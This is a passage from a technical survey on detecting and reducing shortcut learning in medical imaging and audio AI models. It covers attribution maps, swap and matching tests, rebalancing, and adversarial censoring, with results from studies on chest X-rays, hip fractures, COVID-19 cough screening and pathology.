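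Another weakness of removing the image is that the result depends on how a model behaves without one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray, so the test gave no information about that model. The study relied mainly on swaps instead, keeping the question but replacing the X-ray with one from another patient, whose label for the finding was either the same or different. A perfect reader of X-rays would change every correct answer when the label changes and none when it stays the same.

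The four systems that used the image changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers in the first case and 18% to 26% in the second. Another system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed about 15% and 14%, so its answers changed with the image but not with the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. It still scored 59.7% on questions about whether a finding was present, because the correct answer to most of them was yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

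Lotfinia and colleagues can thus tell whether an answer depends on the image, but not whether it depends on the disease. X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax often also show a chest drain, so a model that relies only on drains would pass much of the swap test. To test for a particular shortcut, researchers have to change that cue and nothing else in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the text markers.

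### Attribution maps

Developers who do not know which cue to change often start with an *attribution map*, a picture of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's score s. The simplest version computes, for each pixel xᵢ,

importance of pixel i = |∂s / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages such maps over several copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM works on the coarser grid of features that the network has computed by its last convolutional layer, weights each feature by its effect on the score and adds them up.

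A map can expose a shortcut at a glance if the cue is an object in one place. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) shows an X-ray that a model correctly classified as showing a fracture. The map highlighted the patient's neck brace rather than the broken collarbone, which was partly outside the image.

Testing whether maps work as a general method of discovering shortcuts requires models whose shortcuts the experimenter already knows. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by planting an artefact in one class of the training images. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and the artefact was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the artefact,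 they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the artefact if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the artefact's class, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

Maps for images with the artefact usually highlighted the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. However, a developer who doesn't know about the artefact may be looking at images without it, where the maps of the shortcut model and the normal model were too similar to reveal the problem. The maps of a normal model also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use. A tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so a map can highlight it whether or not it affects the diagnosis.

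The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Among participants who had not heard about possible artefacts, none of the explanations helped to detect the shortcut. Among those who had, only *concept activation* helped, and only for visible artefacts. This method measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects the prediction. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

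Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible artefact. The developer should compute the maps on images that contain the artefact, and for the class associated with it.

Diffuse cues are harder to detect with saliency maps, which show the regions that influence a model's output but not which features of those regions the model uses. Scanner noise and contrast cover the whole image, including the lungs. A network that relies on noise in the lungs can therefore produce the same map as one that relies on signs of disease, and a doctor would find the map reassuring.

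### Comparing maps across models

Achara and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing maps statistically. Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks: the model under test (T), a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced (B), and a network trained to predict the attribute itself (S). Each network produces a map for every test image. The researchers divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance in each map, and take each region's median rank across all images. This gives one ranking per network: R_T, R_B and R_S.

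The test and attribute networks might both concentrate on the centre of the chest simply because most of the anatomy is there. OSCAR therefore predicts R_T and R_S from R_B by linear regression and correlates what remains:

ρ = corr(R_T − R̂_T, R_S − R̂_S)

where R̂_T and R̂_S are the predicted rankings. A high ρ means that the tested model departs from the baseline in the direction of the network that looks for the attribute.

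In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained models to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on 10,000 CheXpert images. Nearly all the patients with an effusion were women and nearly all the others were men; only 50 images broke this pattern. The correlation ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the image was divided. It fell towards zero as the share of such images rose to 40%. Without the baseline correction, the correlation between R_T and R_S hardly changed on these X-rays, so the correction is essential.

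The same experiment shows that a probe can reveal little about how much a model relies on a shortcut. A probe recovered sex from the representation of the most biased effusion model, a ResNet50, with an AUROC of 0.924. A probe of the balanced model did almost as well, at 0.909, although that model's worst-group accuracy was much higher.

OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to ρ. To check the map, the researchers reduced the influence of those regions on a trained model's predictions. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the shortcut was gender, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. For effusion in chest X-rays, where the shortcut was sex, worst-group accuracy changed little, rising from 26% to 30% for one network and falling from 35% to 33% for the other. The cue for sex may be too spread out for masking to remove, or the effusions may lie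 in the same regions.

OSCAR requires the attribute's value for every training image, aligned images, and enough balanced data to train the baseline. A developer with all of these can measure worst-group accuracy directly, so OSCAR is mainly useful for showing where the shortcut lies.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes the attribute

Most models encode age or sex to some extent, so changing the encoding and observing the effect is more informative than detecting it. Achara and colleagues cite shortcut testing, a method by Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) that varies how strongly a disease model encodes an attribute and measures whether the performance gap between patient groups changes with it. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, and probes recover age from them with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.9. If the difference in the share of missed cases between old and young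 patients rises steadily from 2 percentage points in the version that encodes age least to 12 in the version that encodes it most, the model probably uses age as a shortcut. A gap of 12 points in all five versions would need another explanation, perhaps that the disease is harder to see in older patients.

According to Achara and colleagues, Brown's team found that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this encoding does not always drive unfair predictions. Removing an attribute because a probe can detect it may therefore discard useful information without making predictions fairer. One weakness of the test is that training a model to encode less about age may also change what it encodes about the disease. The test also covers only attributes that someone has chosen and labelled.

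Another response to unreliable tests is to run many at once. *ShortKit-ML* combines a set of detectors that examine a model's representations. On artificial data without any shortcut, 3 of 12 detectors flagged one, but a rule that required at least 7 to do so gave no false positives. The rule was also less sensitive. Only 5 detectors flagged a weak shortcut, too few to trigger the rule, and no more than 8 flagged even the strong ones. Like a single probe, the combination shows only what a representation encodes.

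### External tests

All the methods so far depend on somebody suspecting the right attribute or recognizing the cue in a picture. An external test does not, because unfamiliar data can break a correlation that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues give a clear example. They trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx, where their detectives had found shortcuts, and one on the Henry Ford data, where they had not. These are the AUROCs:

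| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by the internal test would have picked the worse model. The external tests do not identify why the COVIDx model's performance fell so sharply. Contrast and sharpness probably contributed, but its training data came from many sources and may have contained other artefacts that the analysis could not detect.

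The stable results of the Henry Ford model are encouraging, but they don't rule out a shortcut. If all these hospitals used portable X-ray machines more often for COVID-19 patients than for other patients, a model that relied on the marks of a portable machine would perform equally well at each of them. A model that relied on chest drains would likewise perform well wherever doctors use them.

An external test is most useful at a hospital that examines and treats patients differently from the training hospitals, not just one in a different location. If no such hospital is available, developers can find patients without the suspected shortcut, such as people with a pneumothorax but no chest drain, and report the model's results for them separately.

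## Matched control sets and rebalancing

A shortcut depends on a correlation between an attribute and the label, so one remedy is to choose or weight the cases to remove the correlation. Matching the test set measures how much a finished model relies on the attribute but doesn't change the model. Matching at recruitment keeps the correlation out of the data. Rebalancing the training set is meant to prevent a model from learning the shortcut when the data already contain the correlation. All three methods require somebody to identify the attribute and record it for every case.

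### How to match

Researchers begin by listing the suspected confounders, such as age, scanner and ward. In *exact matching*, they sort people into strata whose members have the same value for every variable on the list, then take equal numbers of diseased and healthy people from each stratum. If the list is long, few people agree on everything, so researchers may instead pair each diseased patient with the most similar healthy one. A common measure of similarity, Gower's distance, averages the differences between patients i and j over K variables:

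d(i, j) = (1/K) · Σ dₖ(i, j)

For a categorical variable such as the scanner, dₖ is 0 if the patients have the same value and 1 if they differ. For a numerical variable such as age, dₖ is the difference between their values divided by the variable's range in the data.

The next step is to check the balance by comparing the two groups on every variable. A significance test is a poor check on its own because it detects less as the sample shrinks, so discarding data can make an imbalance seem to vanish. The last step is to count the discarded images. In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, exact matching on the drain yields 10 pairs with a drain and 20 without, or 60 images. The drain rule now flags a third of the diseased patients and a third of the healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, as intended, but matching has discarded 70 of the 100 pneumothoraces.

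Weighting keeps everybody but does not avoid the loss. For the healthy patients to have drains as often as the diseased ones, each of the 10 healthy patients with a drain must count 8 times and each of the 890 without one about 0.02 times. The usual formula for the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

then gives about 16 for the 900 healthy patients, because ten of them carry 80% of the weight.

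### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used a matched test set to find out what a fracture detector had learned. They had 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each image came with five patient variables (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables, including the scanner, department, technician, radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A network could predict all of these variables from the X-ray better than chance, and it predicted the scanner's model with an AUROC of 1.00.

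The researchers trained the fracture detector on 17,587 images and tested it on the other 5,970. They then kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose a similar number of controls in different ways. For the matched sets, they chose controls using Gower's distance.

| Test set | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Controls chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
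| Controls matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Controls matched on patient and hospital process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random controls show that discarding images did not by itself lower the score. With full matching, the detector did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had predicted fractures indirectly, through the other variables. The hospital process variables alone had predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers would have missed the problem if they had matched only on age and sex.

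The detector's design probably contributed to this result. The researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, passed them through a frozen encoder trained on everyday photographs, and reduced its 2,048 outputs to the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of these ten, so the classifier's input was dominated by the scanner and may not have preserved a thin fracture line. Badgeley's team also ran the matching test on a detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, although fewer variables were available for matching.

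There is reason to penalize a hip fracture detector for using age, even though age is a real risk factor, because the radiologist also knows the patient's age. If the detector's score already reflects age and the radiologist adjusts for it again, the same evidence counts twice. In a simulation, the patient variables alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Combining them with the detector's score as if the two were independent raised it to 0.84, while a model trained on image and patient variables together reached 0.86, so double counting reduced performance only slightly here.

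### COVID-19 in the voice

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that a network could recognize COVID-19 from a cough. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) reported an AUROC of 0.97 for people who had taken an official test. They also reported that their network detected every infected person without symptoms but wrongly flagged 16.8% of uninfected people, and they proposed using it for daily screening in schools and workplaces. Volunteers had recorded themselves on a website and reported their own diagnoses. The researchers took all the positives, about 2,660 people, and drew an equal number of negatives at random. This balanced the classes, but the two groups could still differ in age, country or symptoms.

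Country is a plausible shortcut because Laguarta and colleagues had first trained one component of the network to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs. It did so with 86% accuracy, and they found its features the most useful for detecting COVID-19. In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) criticize the lack of demographic information such as region and age. They also say it is unclear whether Laguarta's team kept the people without symptoms out of the training data. Without matching, the 0.97 could reflect the disease, differences between the volunteers, or both.

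Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested the idea for the British government. They counted 93 published papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 of which reported an AUROC or F1 score above 0.90. Their own data came from 67,842 adults in England who had recently taken a laboratory test, 23,514 of whom tested positive. The participants recorded coughs, breaths and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

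With a random split into training and test data, the best network, which used the spoken sentence, reached an AUROC of 0.846. The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people by exact matching on gender, ten-year age band, the programme that had recruited them and six yes-or-no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all. On this set, a network trained on unmatched data had an AUROC of 0.619. On a second matched set of 4,196 people who had joined later, the AUROC was 0.621.

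The mix of participants explains much of the high first score. Most infected participants had sought a test because they felt ill, so about 96% of the infected group had symptoms, compared with an estimated 65% of infected people in general. The table compares the network with the rule "infected if the person has any symptoms".

| Population | AUROC of the symptom rule | AUROC of the audio network |
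|---|---|---|
| Participants as recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched participants | 0.50 | 0.619 |

The network's score fell with the rule's when the population changed, and fell again when matching made the rule useless. We would expect this if the network mostly detected whether people were ill, although equal scores do not prove that the network and the rule picked out the same people.

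For a fairer comparison, Coppock and colleagues trained a model on a checklist of symptoms plus age, gender, smoking and ethnicity. In the simulated general population, it had an AUROC of 0.757, better than the audio network. Adding the network's output raised this to 0.787, a statistically clear gain, so the recordings did contribute something. On another research group's data, the checklist reached 0.81, while two audio networks reached 0.68 and 0.66. The British checklist could have been stronger if it had included fever and loss of taste, which the survey had asked about.

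Whether a gain of 0.03 matters depends on how people use the test. Coppock's team measured its value in infections prevented. If a false negative does no extra harm, the expected benefit per person tested is

π · sensitivity · (R − ε) − (1 − π) · (1 − specificity) · ε

where π is the share of people infected, R the number of infections that isolating an infected person prevents, and ε the cost of isolating anybody, in the same unit. Take a prevalence of 2%, R = 1 and the symptom rule, which finds 65% of infected people and clears 80% of the others. If isolation costs 0.02, testing 1,000 people is worth about nine prevented infections. If it costs 0.2, the test does more harm than good. When the researchers compared the checklist with and without audio over a range of such assumptions, neither was always better.

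The remaining AUROC of 0.62 may not come from audible effects of COVID-19 either. In one exploratory analysis, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. The replacements could not contain effects of infection, yet the AUROC of a simpler classifier fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers take this as a sign of unmeasured confounders, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms, but call the results inconclusive.

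### What matching at recruitment could have saved

Volunteers came from two programmes. Test and Trace tested people who suspected an infection, while REACT tested a random sample of the population. According to Pigoli and colleagues, these were the numbers in the first phase of the study:

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT | 164 | 22,857 |

The rule "infected if recruited through Test and Trace" would have an AUROC of 0.97. A network can't detect the recruitment programme directly from audio, but the two programmes differed in why and when people took the test, which may affect how they sound. Exact matching on the programme can produce at most 962 + 164 = 1,126 pairs of infected and uninfected people from these 37,018, even with no other matching criteria.

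This limit also affected training on matched data. Coppock and colleagues built a matched training set of 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people, but left the programme out of the matching variables to keep the sample large. At least 1,637 of the uninfected people and at most 164 of the infected people must therefore have come from REACT. The programme still predicted infection in this set, although the symptoms on the list no longer did. Training on the matched set instead of ordinary data raised the AUROC from 0.619 to 0.635 on the first matched test set, but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.604 on the later one. The smaller training set may have contributed to this mixed result.

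Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching before recruitment begins. For each infected person, a study could invite an uninfected person of similar age, with the same symptoms, who was tested at the same centre in the same week. This avoids collecting thousands of recordings that are later discarded. But the researchers have to know the confounders in advance. The share of infected people in such a sample is also artificial, so the model's scores need recalibrating before use.

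### Controlling for symptoms only at test time

In *SympCoughNet*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) object to matching the training data. They argue that matching leaves fewer cases to learn from, and that removing the symptoms, which are strong evidence of COVID-19, may lead a network to rely on other confounders. The matched training set above shows that this worry is reasonable. Their network takes 14 reported symptoms as input along with the cough. On the British data it reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.813 for a version without the symptoms. They controlled for gender and symptoms only in testing, by reporting results for separate groups of participants.

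| Test participants | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.947 | 89.3% |
| Women | 0.952 | 88.9% |
| Men | 0.942 | 88.8% |
| With abdominal pain | 0.920 | 89.5% |
| With any cough | 0.853 | 84.1% |
| With fever | 0.722 | 95.6% |
| With loss of taste | 0.637 | 95.2% |

Accuracy is misleading in the last two rows. Nearly everybody in this dataset who had lost their sense of taste was probably infected, so a model could reach about 95% accuracy by calling them all positive. The tested model's AUROC of 0.637 shows that it separated infected from uninfected people poorly within that group.

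The AUROC of 0.853 among people with a cough is not directly comparable with the 0.619 that Coppock's team found when they held several symptoms, age, gender and recruitment programme constant. Selecting people who cough holds only one symptom constant. The other 13 still vary, and the network receives them as input, so it could do well in this group without using the recording.

The full network's accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 81.75% for a small network given only the symptoms, which is a better argument for the recordings. But Lin and colleagues split the participants at random and did not match them on recruitment programme, so the extra accuracy may partly come from traces of the programme in the recordings. Testing on people from the same programme with identical symptoms would help settle this.

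### Tumour biomarkers and the wrong thing to match on

Researchers also train networks to predict mutations from pathology slides, which could save the cost of a genetic test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood et al., *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examined such predictions in more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network that recognizes MSI can therefore appear to recognize BRAF mutations, and confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment.

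To illustrate how large the effect could be, using invented figures, suppose that 15% of tumours have MSI, and that half of those have a BRAF mutation, compared with 5% of the others. A network that recognized only MSI would flag 64% of the tumours with a BRAF mutation and 8.5% of those without one, for an AUROC of 0.78. But its AUROC would be 0.5 among tumours with MSI, and also 0.5 among those without it.

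The researchers tested networks within such strata, for example only on tumours with MSI or only on high-grade breast cancers. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy "fell substantially" but gives no figure. It also reports that for some biomarkers the networks scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

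A network's performance can drop within strata even if it relied on relevant features. If a mutation makes tumours grow in a more disordered way, and pathologists grade them higher for that reason, the grade is partly a consequence of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes some of the mutation's visible effect. The test measures what the network adds to the grade, which is useful for a hospital that already has the grade, but it cannot establish whether the mutation is visible at all.

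Coppock and colleagues made the same choice deliberately. They matched on cough, which is a consequence of COVID-19 and one way the infection becomes audible, to test whether a network can detect anything that people couldn't report themselves. This was the right question for a screening tool, since a questionnaire is simpler than a recording. However, the matched test set provides little evidence about people without symptoms, for whom a questionnaire is least useful, because they make up only 7% of it, or roughly 60 infected people.

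Matching on a collider can even create a shortcut. Suppose researchers studying pneumonia take cases and controls from hospital wards, and pneumonia and broken ribs are the only reasons for admission. Every control then has broken ribs, while few of the pneumonia patients do, so a network could rule out pneumonia whenever it detected a fracture. Enrolment had a similar effect in the audio study. Symptoms and infection both influenced who took part, and the correlation between them was 0.66 among participants, compared with 0.15 in the simulated general population.

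### Rebalancing the training data

In the invented archive, the four groups contain 80, 20, 10 and 890 cases. A developer can discard cases until every group has ten (*subsampling*), repeat cases from the smaller groups until every group has 890 (*oversampling*), or keep the data as they are and multiply each case's error by a weight (*reweighting*):

minimize (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ),  where wᵢ = n / (4 · n_g)

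and n_g is the number of cases in the group to which case i belongs. A drained patient without a pneumothorax gets a weight of 25, and an undrained one without a pneumothorax 0.28. Each group then contributes a quarter of the total, so the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis.

Equal groups also raise the share of pneumothoraces from 10% to 50%, which makes the model's scores too high for the clinic. A different weight,

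wᵢ = p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a)

removes the correlation but keeps the original shares of disease and drains. The drained patient without a pneumothorax then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 8.1.

Balancing only the classes leaves the shortcut in place. If the developer keeps the 100 patients with pneumothorax and draws 100 others at random, about 99 of those others will have no drain, and the drain rule will be right for 89% of the selected cases. Badgeley and colleagues note that developers usually balance classes this way.

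Each method has a drawback. Subsampling leaves only 40 of the 1,000 images. Oversampling trains the network on the same ten X-rays 89 times each, and a large network can memorize them. Reweighting also led to memorization in the hair-colour experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

Subsampling can work well even though it discards data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses support vector machines, linear classifiers whose boundary depends on the training cases closest to it. A large group contains more extreme cases than a small one because it has more members, and these cases can shift the boundary in a way that raises the small group's error. The paper proves that cutting all groups to the same size reduces the worst group's error when extreme values are common. The proof does not cover deep networks.

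*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared subsampling and reweighting with more elaborate methods on common benchmarks. The simple methods matched the best worst-group accuracy, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. The paper also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. The next section gives rebalancing's scores in a 2026 medical benchmark.

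The archive shows why labels are so useful at that stage. A developer comparing models by average accuracy would choose the drain rule (97%) over a model that uses the lung itself (92%). Worst-group accuracy would reverse the choice, but it requires enough cases from the rare groups. A validation set of 200 images from the archive would contain about four undrained pneumothoraces and two drained patients without a pneumothorax, so a single error could change worst-group accuracy by 25 or 50 percentage points.

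Rebalancing also becomes impractical with many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no diagnosis define 2,048 groups, more than the number of images in the archive. Reweighting cannot help when a group has no images. The COVID-19 X-ray datasets with one source for each diagnosis had two empty groups, so rebalancing them would have required collecting the missing cases.

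## Adversarial censoring and other ways to remove the artefact from the representation

Unlike rebalancing, *adversarial censoring* changes the encoder and leaves the training cases as they are. The developer trains a second network to recover the shortcut attribute from the representation, while training the encoder to prevent this. If nothing in the representation distinguishes patients with a chest drain from those without one, the last layer can't use the drain.

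### Two classifiers and one encoder

Two classifiers receive the representation z = f(x). One predicts the diagnosis, with an average error L_y. The other, called the *adversary*, predicts the attribute, with an average error L_a. Training adjusts each classifier to reduce its own error, but it adjusts the encoder to minimize

L_y − λ · L_a

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's total improves when the adversary gets worse. The developer sets λ to zero for ordinary training and to a higher value for stricter censoring.

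The adversary's error can only rise so far. If z contains no trace of the drain, the lowest cross-entropy the adversary can reach is the entropy H(a), here in natural logarithms (0.69 if half the patients have a drain). Any trace of the drain allows a lower error. For the best possible adversary, the difference H(a) − L_a is the *mutual information* I(z; a), which measures how much z reveals about the attribute. Apart from a constant, the encoder then minimizes

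L_y + λ · I(z; a)

so λ works like a price. The encoder keeps information about the drain only if this lowers the diagnostic error by more than λ times the amount of information. A small λ can leave a profitable shortcut in place, while a large one can also remove signs of disease that correlate with the attribute.

Some developers update the adversary and the encoder in turn, holding one fixed while the other trains. Others put a *gradient reversal layer* between the two. It passes z forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. If one of the numbers in z is higher for drained patients, the adversary's gradient would normally widen that gap, which would make the adversary more accurate. The reversed gradient narrows the gap instead, so one ordinary training run can update all three parts together.

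### From domain adaptation to brain signals and X-rays

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2015). They wanted to adapt a model to a new, unlabelled source of images, so their adversary predicted which source an image came from. In the same year, Edwards and Storkey's *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* used adversarial training for fairness, with an adversary that predicted a protected attribute instead. The medical studies below follow this second approach, which requires the attribute's value for every training case but no data from the place where the model will be used.

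*Learning Invariant Representations from EEG via Adversarial Inference* (Ozdenizci, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied censoring to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the study, 48 volunteers imagined moving the left or the right hand, 100 times each, and a network was trained to predict which hand from the EEG. Signals differ so much between people that such systems usually need calibrating for each new user. The team therefore tried to remove the person's identity from the representation. They trained on 40 people at a time and tested on the other eight.

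Without censoring, the adversary identified the right person out of 40 in 31% to 63% of trials, depending on the network, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The researchers raised λ to lower this figure, but not enough to reduce accuracy on the hand task. Censoring improved accuracy on new people by a statistically significant amount for two of the three networks. The third, EEGNet, has far fewer weights and showed no detectable gain. One person's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, but the researchers acknowledge that large gains were not consistent.

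This was a favourable case for censoring because everybody had imagined each hand equally often. Identity alone therefore couldn't predict the correct answer, and removing it didn't conflict with the task. The experiment shows that censoring can help a model work for new people, but it is weaker evidence about attributes that correlate with the label, and shortcuts depend on that correlation.

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, dealt with the view, the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest. Portable machines, which are used for sicker patients, usually send the beam from front to back, so in most hospitals the front-to-back images show more disease. In CheXpert the pattern was reversed, with pneumonia in 2.1% of the front-to-back images and 3.9% of the others. A model that learned CheXpert's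 pattern could therefore make errors at other hospitals.

Their adversary received only the model's pneumonia score, not the whole representation, and had to predict the view from that one number. They set λ to 1, trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another institution. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
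|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial censoring | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input to the last layer | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Training set matched on view | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Censoring lowered the AUROC by 0.044 inside CheXpert and raised it by 0.036 outside it. MIMIC-CXR did not record the view, so Janizek and colleagues could not check directly whether the view explained the gain. Instead, they drew training sets of 20,000 images in which pneumonia was equally common in both views or 2, 10 or 100 times as common in one of them. As the imbalance grew, the external AUROC of an ordinary network fell at each step, from 0.65 to 0.57, which supports their explanation. Censoring age, which they did not expect to be a shortcut here, did not improve the external AUROC (0.695).

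The comparison with rebalancing is less convincing. Matching meant deleting about 77,000 X-rays, which could explain its low scores. But the reweighting was mild. With prevalences this close, a pneumonia case gets a weight of roughly 1.1 in one view and 0.6 in the other. It is hard to see why those weights would lower the internal AUROC by 0.1, so something else may have gone wrong in training the reweighted model.

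Because the adversary received only the score, the encoder could keep information about the view as long as the score didn't depend on it. The censored network still encoded the view but didn't use it for the diagnosis. Its representation separated the views clearly, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that separated diseased from healthy images. The correlation between the two directions was 0.197 with ordinary training and 0.008 with censoring.

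### Why complete invariance forces errors

If the diagnosis and the attribute agree in 95% of cases, a perfect diagnosis predicts the attribute with 95% accuracy. An encoder that removes every trace of the attribute must therefore make the diagnosis worse. Removing every trace requires *marginal* invariance, which means that z has the same distribution in patients with and without the attribute.

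Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, cite a bound by Zhao and Gordon on how much worse. It takes only a few steps to derive. Under marginal invariance, the model flags the same share q of patients in both attribute groups. If a share π of a group has the disease, the model must be wrong about at least |π − q| of that group, because it flags too many or too few people. Adding this up for prevalences π₁ and π₀ gives

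error rate with the attribute + error rate without it ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

The limit is severe when the correlation is strong. For two groups of equal size:

| Label and attribute agree in | Prevalence with / without the attribute | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 50% / 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% / 30% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% / 5% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% / 0% | 50% |

When the groups differ in size, overall accuracy can hide the damage. In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, 89% of drained patients and 2% of undrained patients have a pneumothorax. An invariant model makes the fewest errors by flagging 2% of each group. It can then classify every undrained patient correctly and reach 92% overall accuracy, but it misses 78 of the 80 pneumothoraces in drained patients.

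Janizek's team largely avoided this problem because the two prevalences, 2.1% and 3.9%, differ by only 1.8 percentage points. In the COVID-19 datasets with a different source for each diagnosis, the difference is 100 points, and a model that met the requirement would do no better than chance.

One remedy is to rebalance the data before censoring, so that the disease is equally common with and without the attribute. The bound is then zero, and a perfect diagnosis no longer reveals the attribute. Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues did this in *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (2022). They pooled four EEG datasets on emotion and balanced the emotions within each person and each dataset before censoring the dataset's identity.

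Another option is to censor within each class, so that the adversary compares drained with undrained patients separately among those with a pneumothorax and those without. The encoder may then keep as much information about the drain as the diagnosis implies, but no more. Smedemark-Margulies, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this conditional censoring in *AutoTransfer*. It requires enough misaligned cases, because an adversary that sees only a few undrained pneumothoraces can't learn much about how they differ from drained ones. If a class contains only one value of the attribute, the adversary can't make the comparison in that class.

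Conditional censoring produces a score that can't be calibrated in both groups if their prevalences differ. In the earlier example with prevalences of 75% and 25%, lung findings that are three times as likely with disease as without it mean a 90% probability of disease for a patient with a drain and 50% for one without. A score based on the lung alone is the same for both patients. This is the intended result for a chest drain, since the 40-point difference comes from the drain, but for age or another real risk factor it discards information that should affect the prediction.

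### What invariance discards

Petersen and colleagues raise an objection that applies even when prevalence is the same in every group. Mild and severe cases share a label, and one group may have a higher proportion of severe cases than another. If z must have the same distribution among the sick patients in both groups, the encoder has to give a severe case in one group the same representation as a milder case in the other. Patients with similar disease then receive different scores because of their group, which the method was meant to prevent.

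The same happens when the disease is harder to see in one group, for example because breast tissue or fat obscures part of the image. A good model should be less certain about those patients, but an invariant representation cannot reflect that. Invariance also does not carry over to new data. An encoder that removes all information about sex from the representations of one hospital's patients may not do so for another's, where the mix of disease is different.

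Petersen's team concludes that a model is not unfair merely because it encodes age, sex or race. How far their objection applies to an artefact depends on where the artefact came from. If a hospital assigns patients to two scanners at random, disease should be equally severe in both groups on average, so censoring the scanner should discard little of value. But the presence of a drain or the use of a portable machine also reflects how ill the patient is, so censoring it, even within each class, can remove information about severity.

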